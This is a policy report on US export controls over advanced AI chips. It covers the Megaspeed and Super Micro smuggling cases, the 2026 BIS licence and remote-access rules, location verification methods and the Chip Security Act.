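C4ADS also examined the ownership of Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, and describes a network of ultimate owners who "may have ties" to China. Bloomberg and *The New York Times* reported that Megaspeed had imported $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025. The possible ties are a reason to investigate, but nobody has shown how much of the hardware, if any, went on to China.

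### Megaspeed

Megaspeed began in 2015 as 7Road International and took its present name in March 2023. According to Thairath, a Thai news outlet, a Chinese gaming company sold it to a British Virgin Islands company controlled by Alice Huang, who later ran Megaspeed. In November 2023 that company sold it to a Singapore shell company owned by Tan Yong Pong, now Megaspeed's chief executive. Khaleej Times' *What is Megaspeed?* (2026) uses business filings to identify the present owner as Swiftdata, which was registered in Singapore in October 2023. The same two Singapore citizens are the only listed officers of both firms, so a routine ownership search would have ended in Singapore.

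Megaspeed's accounts also raised questions, because they showed no revenue in 2023 and $294 million in 2024, while its assets grew from $33 million to $3 billion. According to customs data from Malaysia and Indonesia cited by Thairath, the company imported about 136,000 Nvidia chips.

Some of the money came from a company with a Chinese parent. *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026), citing *The Financial Times*, reports that Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, Apex Enterprise Solutions, lent to Megaspeed in 2024. The loan went through Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, which pledged its entire business as security. A lender with such security can have strong influence over a company without owning any of it, so a seller that checked only for the buyer's ultimate parent would miss that influence.

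The US Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. Late that year, BIS officials inspected Megaspeed's site in Malaysia and, according to Tom's Hardware, found servers still sealed in shipping crates when they should have been running. Servers may be left in crates because they will be shipped elsewhere, or because the site lacks space or power for them.

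Mint's *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024* reports the next steps, citing a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments. In May 2025, investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. That month, BIS officials and Singaporean law enforcement also did an end-use check at Megaspeed's site and interviewed Huang, identified in the statement as its chief executive at the time. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. The two departments did not publish what the check found.

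*Khaleej Times* cites media reports that Huang's post as managing director ended in November 2023, but Megaspeed says she left in August 2025. Anyone who relied on the list of officers might not have known whom to ask about the company's purchases.

Singapore's police confirmed in October 2025 that they were investigating Megaspeed for suspected breaches of domestic law. Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, but it prosecutes fraud. In a separate case over 917 servers, prosecutors have charged five people and six companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. After the US listed Megaspeed in November 2026, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said Singapore's investigation was continuing, according to The News International's *Singapore doubles down on Megaspeed investigation*. He added that the authorities had earlier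 questioned Huang and released her because they had no basis to prosecute her.

Malaysia is investigating whether any of the chips imported by Speedmatrix, a Megaspeed subsidiary, have left the country. Speedmatrix didn't need a permit to import them, but exporting US-designed AI chips has required one since July 2025, and the trade ministry says it never granted Speedmatrix one, according to Știrile ProTV's *Malaezia anchetează o filială Megaspeed*. Any exports by Speedmatrix since then would therefore have been unlawful, but the lack of a permit doesn't prove that the chips are still in Malaysia. Malaysia's prime minister has said there is no evidence that Megaspeed's hardware has left. On 12 November 2026, Megaspeed announced that a US law firm would count its chips, but it didn't say how many it owned.

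On 23 November, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six linked companies, including Speedmatrix and Apex, on its Entity List. Sellers now need a licence to supply them with any item under US export control, and officials will deny applications by default, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). The listing came 17 months after Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed. Nvidia's own list was internal, so during those months another seller could have checked the government's list and not found Megaspeed on it.

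According to HeadTopics' *US-Sanktionen* (2026), former US official Chris McGuire argues that the listing has little effect because BIS did not extend it to chips made abroad with US technology. A separate worldwide rule already brings many of these chips under US control, so the gap may be smaller than he suggests. Megaspeed says its business is lawful and complies with US export controls, and Alibaba says Apex never diverted chips. By late November, US authorities had announced no charges against Megaspeed.

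### The licence for five countries

When servers left the United States for Malaysia or Singapore in the Earthmade case, the exporter needed no licence for that first journey. BIS changed this with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. According to the National Law Review (2026), advanced chips and the servers that contain them now need a licence for export to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. The requirement also covers transfers within each country, so it applies if a distributor in Kuala Lumpur sells servers to a firm across the street. (Another part of the rule deals with remote access to data centres.)

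The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviews applications case by case, considering US national security and foreign policy, the quality of the destination country's export controls, and how well that country cooperates on enforcement. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) also applies case-by-case review to certain chips bound for China, replacing a presumption of denial.

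The exporter needs no licence if the end user or ultimate consignee (the party that finally receives the goods) has its headquarters or its ultimate parent in the United States. The exporter must then file a monthly report, due on the first business day of the following month.

| Field in the monthly report | What it tells BIS | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Parties and their ultimate parents | Who sold, who received and who owns them | A buyer may be acting for someone else |
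| Ultimate destination and any additional end users | Where the goods should end up and who will use them | The exporter may have only the buyer's word |
| Export classification, to the paragraph | Which control applies | A false description of the goods gives a false code |
| Product name and SKU (the seller's product code) | Which model changed hands | Every unit of the model has the same code |
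| TPP | How powerful the product is | It describes the model, not the unit |
| Quantity | How many units to look for | It does not show which units they are |
| Transaction date | When the sale took place | The goods may have moved on before the report arrives |

These fields do not include a serial number. If an exporter reports 100 servers and an inspector later counts 100 at the destination, the inspector cannot tell from the report alone whether they are the same machines. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that people showed inspectors dummy servers after the real ones had gone to China.

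The exception also depends on the ownership check, which a front company can pass. Hao Global, Janford and Earthmade were all headquartered in the United States. A smuggler could try to name the Malaysian branch of such a company as the end user, and BIS would then receive a report after the sale instead of an application before it.

The United Arab Emirates is not one of the five countries. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains that the new rule keeps a licence requirement for the UAE to the extent that a separate July 2026 rule requires one, with a presumption of approval. Holland & Knight mention an exception for transactions involving only preapproved parties. The UAE was already on the list of countries that needed a licence under the 2023 rules, although Holland & Knight present the requirement as new.

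### The burden on lawful trade

Companies that obey the law do most of the work these controls require. Holland & Knight, which advises exporters, sees a significant new burden for businesses from chip designers to cloud providers. Chip designers headquartered in Israel, for example, cannot qualify as "authorised" under the new rule, so they face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them. Smugglers who label servers as computer parts don't apply for licences, but a Malaysian university that wants a few servers may now have to wait for one.

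Supporters of the controls can reply that, according to Outlook India's *Megaspeed Was Investigated By US Agencies In 2024*, the Justice and Commerce departments have charged 17 people in six investigations over semiconductors worth billions of dollars. A licence also requires an official who earns nothing from the sale to review the buyer's story. On Earthmade's alleged route, smugglers using false papers had to deceive only an honest manufacturer before the servers left. Under the new rule, they would also have to deceive BIS, unless they avoided the application by misdescribing the goods. C4ADS wants companies to treat compliance as a continuing duty and governments to verify end users after the sale, which would add work but could catch goods that had passed every check on paper.

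This reply is stronger for the licence than for the monthly report, which reaches BIS after the sale and does not identify individual machines. Most of the report's fields should take little work to fill in, since a careful exporter already has the information. Server makers also keep serial numbers for warranties, so adding them would take little more work. BIS is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January 2027.

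## Confirming where chips are after delivery

Servers can arrive at the address on their paperwork and be moved a week later. Neither an end-user statement nor BIS's monthly report would reveal the move, so someone has to inspect the site after delivery. Two sets of inspectors made such visits in the Super Micro case, and prosecutors allege that smugglers had prepared for both.

### The Super Micro case

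In March 2026, the U.S. Department of Justice announced charges against three men in *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*. The department does not name the manufacturer involved, but press reports identify it as Super Micro, a Californian company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. The three men are Wally Liaw, who co-founded the company and sat on its board, Steven Chang, a general manager in its Taiwan office, and Willy Sun, an outside broker.

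Prosecutors allege that between 2024 and 2025 a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers at the defendants' direction. False documents named the company as the end user so that the manufacturer would approve the orders. The servers went from the United States to the manufacturer's site in Taiwan and then to the buyer, which had a logistics company repack them in unmarked boxes for China. At least $510 million worth allegedly went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. That would be about 1,800 servers in around three weeks, at the Earthmade order's price of about $280,000 each.

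The manufacturer's compliance team audited the buyer's stock in August 2025 and, according to EconoTimes, recorded 2,107 servers. Prosecutors allege that the team saw non-working dummies in a rented warehouse and that the real servers were already in China. The day before a Commerce Department inspection in December, Sun and another broker allegedly used a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial-number stickers and move them onto the dummies and their boxes. Sun then allegedly posed as an assistant from the buyer's law firm and answered the inspectors' questions. Surveillance cameras filmed the relabelling, and prosecutors later published stills.

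Sun has pleaded guilty to four counts. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* lists them as conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice. EconoTimes dates the plea agreement to 12 November 2026. Sun must give information and testimony if prosecutors ask, and the court plans to sentence him on 8 September 2027.

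Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court on 3 May 2027. Chang remains at large. Sun's plea settles his guilt on those counts, but the rest of the account is still an allegation against Liaw and Chang. Neither Super Micro nor Nvidia is a defendant, and Super Micro denies knowing about the scheme, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*.

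### What a sample can find

An auditor with a day on site cannot test 2,000 servers, so she tests some of them and draws a conclusion about the rest. If she picks them at random, her chance of finding at least one gap is

1 − (1 − share missing × chance of recognising a dummy)^(sample size)

Suppose 5% of the servers at a site are missing and the inspector recognises every dummy she checks. A random sample of 60 gives her about a 95% chance (1 − 0.95^60) of finding at least one missing server. That chance is about the same for a site with 200,000 servers as for one with 2,000. If a larger share is missing, she can check far fewer. In a separate case, prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, allege that 74 of 130 servers entered China. If all 130 should have been in one building, checking five at random would have had about a 99% chance of revealing that some were missing.

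Now suppose she recognises a dummy only one time in ten. Each check then has a 0.5% chance of exposing the fraud instead of 5%, and the chance for the whole sample drops to 1 − 0.995^60, or about 26%. She would have to examine about 600 servers to get back to 95%.

Even 26% may be too hopeful, because the formula treats each check as independent. A disguise that fools an inspector once will probably fool her again on the next rack. If nine inspectors in ten cannot tell these dummies from real servers and the tenth always can, the chance of detection is under 10%, and a larger sample barely improves it. A better test of each server might have helped the compliance team in August 2025, but a larger sample would not have, because the team allegedly already had thousands of dummies in front of it.

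In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, a study for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Avellar and Grunewald (2026) recommend that inspectors check visitors' and staff credentials against a list sent in advance, look for stickers that have been tampered with, and probe the equipment to confirm that it works. As a stronger but slower test, they suggest that inspectors screen the servers by serial number, then switch on a chip so that it can identify itself with its secret key.

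The inspector also needs to know which chips should be on site. BIS has export filings, but these show the total ever shipped to a buyer, not what is on site today. Its general record-keeping rules do not require inventory logs. Only data centres with a special advance approval (Data Center Validated End Users) must keep them and report twice a year. Everywhere else, the inspector may be checking the site against a list its operator wrote.

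### Visits, cameras and returned chips

Avellar and Grunewald compare several methods that could be in use within about a year. The effectiveness ratings below are their judgments, not measured detection rates.

| Method | What the checker gets | How a holder could cheat | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site visit | A direct look at the servers, serial numbers and stock records | Dummies, moved labels, false identities | High |
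| Fixed cameras | A live feed from installed cameras | Synthetic video, dummies | Medium |
| Directed video | A live tour in which staff carry a camera where the auditor tells them | Synthetic video, dummies | Medium |
| Return request | A chip chosen at random, delivered within 24–48 hours | A replica or a swapped serial number | High |
| Timing of replies | A limit on how far the chip is from a known server | A stolen key, a compromised server | High |

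A visit allows the most thorough test, but it takes the most staff time and gives a smuggler notice if it has to be arranged in advance. Avellar and Grunewald would therefore reserve visits for risky exports and for sites where another check has revealed something odd.

Video lets auditors inspect a site without travelling to it. An auditor directing a video tour can ask staff to hold up a code she has just made up or to open a particular rack, which makes it harder to pass off recorded or computer-generated footage as live. For fixed cameras, Avellar and Grunewald recommend models that hold an identity key, placed so that each camera is in view of another. These precautions establish that the picture is live and comes from the right camera. They do much less to expose dummy servers, since a fake server can look real on camera and an auditor watching a screen cannot pull out a board to inspect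 it. In the sampling formula, video makes it easier to check more servers but probably lowers the chance of recognising each dummy.

Under a return request, BIS would pick serial numbers from a register and require the holders to send those chips by an established courier to a nearby US embassy or consulate. Staff there would have time to examine each chip, which makes it easier to identify. The short deadline, meant to show that the chip was in the country when the request arrived, provides only limited evidence of this because a flight from Shenzhen to Kuala Lumpur takes about four hours. A smuggler with a few chips might get one back in time, but one who had sold a thousand to customers in China would find it much harder to retrieve whichever ones BIS named.

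All these methods cover only places and chips that somebody has declared. An inspector who finds 100 genuine servers in a declared warehouse learns nothing about 100 others that the buyer never mentioned. Avellar and Grunewald describe a similar problem in Iraq, where the International Atomic Energy Agency's heavy reliance on inspecting facilities contributed to its failure to detect the country's secret nuclear weapons programme. The agency later began to use a wider range of information about each state.

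### Timing a chip's reply

The timing method uses a landmark, which is a trusted server at a known location. The landmark sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with its secret key and sends it back, and the landmark measures how long the exchange took. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond. In a round trip of 10 milliseconds, the signal can therefore have travelled 2,000 km at most, half of it on the way out:

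distance ≤ ½ × 10 ms × 200 km/ms = 1,000 km

A cautious checker would use the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond, because radio signals can travel faster than signals in fibre. The limit then becomes 1,500 km. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) describes how to combine several such measurements. Each one places the chip inside a circle around a landmark, so the chip must be where all the circles overlap, and any claimed location outside that area is false. Bends in cables and delays at routers make the circles larger than necessary, but this error never rules out the chip's true location.

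Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a signal takes at least 26 milliseconds to travel there and back by fibre, or 17 at the speed of light in a vacuum. A chip that answers a Singapore landmark in 5 milliseconds is therefore not in Shenzhen. If the answer takes 40 milliseconds, the chip may be in Shenzhen, or it may be in Kuala Lumpur behind a slow connection. The holder can also delay the reply or send it by a longer route, but nobody can make it travel faster than light, so only a fast reply is good evidence of where the chip is.

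Avellar and Grunewald warn that smugglers could also shorten the delay by using private cables and fast connections instead of the ordinary internet. This would deceive a checker who assumes ordinary internet speeds, but not one who uses the speed of light as the limit. Added delay can mislead a checker who converts delays into an exact position, so it is safer to treat every measurement as a maximum distance.

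The method is weakest near a border. Hanoi is less than 200 km from China, and a chip that answers a Hanoi landmark in 4 milliseconds could be up to 400 km away by fibre, a range that includes part of southern China. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want dense networks of landmarks near high-risk countries. An earlier paper on the idea, IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, describes timing as much less precise than GPS but harder to fake. GPS signals are also too weak to get through the walls of a data centre.

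Without the signature, the timing would prove only that some computer was nearby. A smuggler could leave a cheap machine in Kuala Lumpur to respond in place of chips in Shenzhen. The machine cannot sign without the chip's key, and it cannot reuse an old answer because the random number is new each time. If it forwards the number to Shenzhen for signing, the round trip takes too long. Signing also takes time, and at fibre speed each extra millisecond adds 100 km to the circle's radius.

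This check works only if the key stays inside the chip. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel point out that someone with physical access to the chip, such as a smuggler, might extract the key. The cheap machine in Kuala Lumpur could then use it to answer correctly. They propose identifying chips by small physical differences in the hardware instead, and report up to 100% accuracy in re-identifying chips in small tests. Those tests don't show how well the method would work across 100,000 chips.

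The landmarks need protecting too, because whoever controls one can report false times. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) cites a protocol that still works when up to a certain share of the landmarks is compromised.

A boxed chip has no power or network connection, so it cannot respond to a timing check. In the Super Micro case, the buyer was supposedly keeping its servers in storage, so a check would have got no response whether or not the real servers were there. A missing response is a warning sign only if someone has set a date by which the chips must be running. US authorities have used a different method for chips in transit. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) quotes a Reuters report that they secretly placed location trackers in selected shipments at high risk of diversion. However,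 a logistics company that repacks the servers may leave the tracker behind with the old box.

*Tracking AI Chips*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), concludes that timing checks, backed by physical inspections to follow up leads, are the most robust and feasible approach. It ranks mail-in inspections below both, whereas Avellar and Grunewald rate return requests as highly as timing. The CSET researchers also think the shortcomings of location checks have received too little attention. They expect such checks to produce leads and raise smugglers' costs, rather than prove where every chip is.

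### Nvidia's own software

Nvidia already has a product that can estimate where its chips are, called Fleet Intelligence, which it introduced in December 2025 mainly as a tool for managing data centres. Customers install a program on their servers that collects data such as temperature, power use and workload and sends them to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. According to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*, an Nvidia official said that the software estimates a chip's location from communication delays with Nvidia's servers. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, notes that the software cannot switch chips off. Jacobs also judged it unlikely to do much against smuggling because it was optional at first.

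Nvidia has since made tracking compulsory for some customers. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that, by November 2026, cloud companies in the region had to enrol to become official Nvidia partners, with preferred access to chips. On 30 November Nvidia extended the requirement to all neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing capacity) outside the United States. The announcement does not require universities or manufacturers with their own servers to take part, and a front company that never intends to switch its servers on will not run the tracking software.

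TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the software reaches more than 100,000 chips, comparable to the 136,000 that Megaspeed alone reportedly imported. Nvidia also plans physical checks after delivery, but it has disclosed no penalties for customers who refuse. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) adds that Nvidia has given no start date and has not said how it will verify locations during BIS audits.

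The software also has a technical gap. It works on three generations of chips, Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, but includes cryptographic attestation only for the newer two. The H100 and H200, which recur in the smuggling cases, are Hopper chips. Avellar and Grunewald report that somebody has already built a rudimentary timing check for the H100, so the obstacle may not be the hardware.

Nvidia does not automatically receive location data from every customer who uses the software. When it does receive the data, it has a conflict of interest, because it is checking on its own customers and may lose a buyer if it finds a diversion. The CSET researchers recommend that a third party certified by BIS run the landmarks to avoid such conflicts.

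### The Chip Security Act

A bill in Congress would turn some of this into law. Members of both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the committee's version at length. Its main duties are these:

- Within one year of enactment, the Commerce Secretary must require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips sent abroad, so that someone can reliably verify whether they have gone to a forbidden destination.
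- Within the same year, the Secretary must issue a rule on reporting. Companies will have to tell BIS whenever the mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted, and whenever there is evidence of tampering.
- The Secretary must also assess stronger mechanisms within two years of enactment, and may require them up to two years after that.

Periodic on-site audits would also qualify as the mechanism, in place of a timing check, and Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists company attestations as another option. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random or at short notice. The Super Micro allegations support this objection, because they describe relabelling the day before a visit that the smugglers knew about. If the Secretary chose attestations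 alone, the new law would only add another document, and false documents are already the usual problem in this trade.

The reporting duty may produce many reports, because a slow reply does not confirm that a chip is in the right place. If 1% of 100,000 chips gave an inconclusive answer in a month, companies would have 1,000 cases to explain. The text allows reasonable time to verify or repair the mechanism, so the number of reports depends largely on how long BIS decides that is.

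In early December 2026 the bill was close to becoming law. Eastland reports in Business Standard that the last lawmaker whose consent was needed had agreed to include it in the annual defence bill with few changes. The final text was not yet public, and Congress still had to pass the defence bill, though it has passed one every year for half a century. If the bill passes that month, the first requirement may not apply to exporters until December 2027.

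### Feasibility, privacy and trust

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. That objection is less convincing now. According to Newsroom America, which relays an interview in MIT Technology Review, Representative Bill Foster says Nvidia's staff told him privately that the company could do the tracking. They put nothing in writing and Nvidia did not confirm his account, but three weeks later the company was requiring location software from its foreign cloud customers. It is still fair to call location checks untested against determined smugglers.

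The cost does not look prohibitive either. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites an IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 landmarks at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. Avellar and Grunewald add less than $1 million for developing the chips' software. The CSET researchers call the cost feasible but "non-trivial", and the Congressional Budget Office (2026) expects the bill's burden on private companies to stay below the threshold that federal law sets for such mandates. These figures do not show how much a small reseller would spend on following up false alarms.

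Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software raises a stronger privacy objection than the timing method does. In the timing method, a chip's signed reply to a random number reveals a rough distance but nothing about the work the chip is doing. Fleet Intelligence also collects how busy each chip is and how much power it draws, which might let an observer work out when a customer is training a model. A government could demand the timing check without demanding this usage data.

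Any function that responds to outside requests gives attackers something new to probe. Hoefer's *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* (2025) argues that the bill risks doing more harm than good, and China's cybersecurity regulator has questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, written in support of the bill, replies that the Act explicitly forbids kill switches and backdoors. But the sentence it quotes only bars reading the Act as requiring a mechanism that hinders the chip, such as a kill switch. A manufacturer could still add one, and the sentence doesn't address ordinary programming errors. Two measures reduce the risk without removing it. Avellar and Grunewald propose giving the location function only a limited connection to the rest of the chip, and Nvidia has published the code of its program so that customers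 can inspect it.

Foreign buyers may still dislike Washington being able to check on their property, and critics of the bill fear that these buyers will turn to Chinese suppliers such as Huawei. Transformer argued in 2025 that few buyers had an equivalent to switch to, because Chinese chips were far behind in quality and quantity. Nvidia had worried about losing customers' trust, yet it has now imposed the software itself. It did so just before congressional hearings, so the decision may reflect political risk more than its expectations of how buyers will react.

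AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* argues that even an insecure location check gives an early signal, which lets BIS send its few inspectors to the right places. This holds as long as officials treat a passed check as only one piece of evidence. If a good ping record exempted a buyer from inspection, a smuggler who had extracted the keys would be safer than with no location checks.

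### Repair, resale and scrapping

A chip may change hands several times after its first delivery, most often for repairs, and the record can stop each time. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, which replaced about 0.45% of them a year because of faults. At that rate, a fleet of 100,000 would need about 450 replacements a year. Each replacement involves two hand-offs, because a faulty chip leaves and a new one with a different serial number arrives. If the operator records only the arrival, its chip count will still be correct and nobody will ask where the old chip went. The operator could also write off a working chip as faulty and sell it. A receipt from the repairer with the serial number and test result would make that harder, provided that the repairer has no share in the sale.

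Resale breaks the chain of custody for legal as well as practical reasons, because the original seller's duty to check on the chips weakens at about the same point as US officials' ability to do so. Nvidia and the server makers are not responsible for what happens after a distributor or reseller sells the chips on, unless they knew that the reseller meant to divert them. They may not deliberately avoid finding out, and they must ask questions when they see warning signs. A foreign reseller is also bound by US export law, but US officials may be unable to inspect its records or premises without its government's cooperation.

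The CSET researchers would make a single body responsible for knowing where each chip should be, however often it changes hands. This could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party. The committee's version of the Chip Security Act would allow, but not require, the Commerce Department to record the location and end user of every advanced chip exported. Rehman wants the record to be compulsory. Both the seller and the buyer would have to record every resale, and access would have to be limited.

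Scrapping is the hardest outcome to confirm, because a destroyed chip does not respond to a landmark, but neither does a chip in storage or one running in China on a network closed to the outside. An operator can therefore claim that it scrapped a missing chip. Discarded casings with genuine serial numbers would also make convincing dummies. A useful disposal record would give the serial number and method of destruction, and name a witness who does not work for the owner. The register should keep the chip's identity and mark it as destroyed. If the chip later responds to a landmark, BIS will know that the disposal record was false and who signed it.

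## Knowing who uses rented computing capacity

A server in Kuala Lumpur can pass every location check while a company in Shenzhen uses it to train a model. The company needs only an account and an internet connection to upload its data, run its programs and download the results, so nothing passes through customs.

For years the US government did not treat renting out computing capacity as an export, reasoning that the supplier ships nothing to the user. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, by the law firm Wiley, traces that position to a 2009 advisory opinion, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014. In October 2023 BIS restricted exports of advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" with headquarters in China, but according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), it did not expressly say that this included renting. Chinese companies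 that could not buy the chips therefore appeared free to rent them, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became regular top-ten importers.

### The layers between a chip and its user

Up to six parties can stand between the floor under a server and the person who benefits from its work.

| Party | What it controls | What its own records normally show |
|---|---|---|
| Building owner | Space, power and cooling | Who rents the hall and how much electricity it uses |
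| Hardware owner | The servers | Serial numbers, purchase and lease contracts |
| Cloud operator | Day-to-day running of the servers | Which account had which machines, and when |
| Reseller | Capacity bought in bulk | Its own customers and their payments |
| Tenant | The machines' work during the rental | What it ran and for whom |
| Tenant's customer | A finished model, or answers from one | What it ordered and received |

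One company often fills several of these roles. When different companies fill them, each record covers only one step. For example, an operator that rents 300 chips to a reseller in Singapore can keep a complete and accurate record of the rental without naming the tenant the reseller passes them on to.

BIS has had trouble deciding which of the companies involved in a data centre should answer for the others. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), BIS redesigned its advance approvals for data centres in January 2025 partly because different companies may own the building, guard it, own the servers, secure the software and use the capacity. In its guidance, BIS asked the owner of the computing hardware to apply. The owner can account for serial numbers, but if it leases its servers out, it may never see a list of tenants.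 The November 2026 rule abolished these approvals, along with the inventory logs that approved data centres had to keep.

### What the operator can see

In a bare-metal rental, the tenant gets a whole server and installs its own operating system. The operator can still switch the machine off, read its temperature and power draw, and measure traffic at the network switches, but it normally cannot see the tenant's programs or files. If 100 servers run near full power for weeks and exchange a lot of data, the tenant is probably training a model, but the operator cannot tell from this which model it is or who ordered the training.

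An operator that rents out virtual machines runs a hypervisor, a program that divides one server among several tenants. The hypervisor assigns the chips, so the operator has an exact log of how many each account used and for how long. The operator can usually also read a virtual machine's memory, though its contracts may forbid this.

Confidential computing prevents the operator from reading the memory of a tenant's virtual machine. The processor encrypts that memory with keys that the hypervisor does not have, and some recent AI chips extend the protection to the data they process. Before uploading anything, the tenant can ask for an attestation that the hardware is genuine and the protection is on. The operator learns nothing about the tenant from this attestation.

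The other parties see less. A building owner can read the electricity meter under all three arrangements, and a hardware owner that is not the operator may see only its lease payments. What a reseller sees depends on what it rents. If it rents whole servers as bare metal and installs its own hypervisor, it has the log of individual tenants, and the operator sees only one customer.

An operator can count the chips it rents to each direct customer without reading anybody's data. It needs contracts, company registers and payment records to identify those customers, and it needs a reseller's help to identify the reseller's tenants.

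### The data-centre rule

BIS's rule, "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors", took effect on 19 November 2026. Bureaucracy Times' *Federal Register Watch* (2026) links to it as document 2026-23529 in the Federal Register. BIS (2026) says the rule aims to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions.

The rule's data-centre part, section 744.24 of the export regulations, concerns companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran ("covered companies"). A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips, or servers containing them, to a foreign data centre if it knows that the data centre gives or will give covered companies access to more than 12 million TPP in total. BIS decides applications case by case. Unlike the five-country licence in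 the same rule, which depends on where the chips go, this control depends on who uses them.

Suppliers do not need the licence if covered companies use the capacity only for a "commercial recommender system", which ranks or suggests products and content, and if the supplier reports the arrangement to BIS. Systems that generate text, images or software do not qualify. An operator that rents out bare-metal servers or confidential virtual machines would find it hard to verify that a tenant runs only a recommender, because the tenant could switch between running one and training a language model.

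### How much is 12 million TPP?

An H100 has a TPP of 15,832 (about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, times 8), so a data centre can give covered companies up to 757 H100s without passing the limit of 12,000,000. With eight chips per server, it would take 95 servers to pass the limit. They would cost about $27 million at the Earthmade order's price of about $280,000 per server.

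National Law Review gives estimates for other hardware:

| Hardware | Approximate TPP per unit | Units needed to pass the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Nvidia GB200 rack (72 B200 chips) | 2,592,000 | 5 |

The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration published in January 2025 and BIS never enforced, would have let each customer receive 26.9 million TPP (about 1,700 H100s) a year without a licence. That limit counted chips shipped, whereas the new one counts access. The new limit is small compared with the largest fleets. If Megaspeed's reported 136,000 chips were all H100s in one data centre, using 0.6% of them would put covered companies over the limit.

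The limit is a crude measure of how much computing a tenant gets because it counts chips, not hours. A covered company that keeps 757 H100s for a year has 6.6 million chip-hours and stays below the limit, but one that takes 1,000 H100s for a weekend goes over with only 48,000 chip-hours, since none of the published summaries mentions a minimum duration. Upgrading an existing covered customer's chips can also push the total over the limit. Replacing 400 H100s with 400 B200s, for example, raises it from 6.3 million to 14.4 million TPP.

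### Three resellers below the limit

Suppose three resellers each rent 300 H100s from operators in Malaysia, and each passes its whole block to a tenant with a Chinese parent company. Each block comes to about 4.7 million TPP, well below the limit, and the three together total 14.2 million.

WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that BIS counts the access that covered companies receive at one data centre or across linked data centres. The count therefore depends on where the chips are and how the sites connect, not on how many resellers are involved. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes linked data centres as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The link can be digital, so the sites may be far apart.

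| Where the three blocks are | TPP that counts together | Result under the new control |
|---|---|---|
| One data centre, tenants with the same Chinese parent | 14.2 million | Licence needed |
| One data centre, three unrelated Chinese tenants | 14.2 million | Licence needed |
| One data centre, but one tenant turns out not to be a covered company | 9.5 million | No licence |
| Three data centres run as one pool | 14.2 million | Licence needed |
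| Three data centres with no link | 4.7 million at each | No licence |

The 2023 control may still require a licence in the last case. BIS now reads "for an entity" in that control as covering exports for a data centre where a covered company uses more than half of the computing capacity. If one of the three unlinked sites has only 500 chips, a tenant with 300 of them uses 60%, so the 2023 control applies even though 300 chips is less than half the new limit.

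The law firms' accounts of the definition do not settle whether sites count as linked when the tenants connect them with their own software. For example, a Chinese parent company could rent through three subsidiaries at three unrelated data centres and use its own software to divide one job among them, without the operators linking anything. Slow connections between distant sites make it difficult to split a large training run this way, but a company could easily split the work of answering users' questions.

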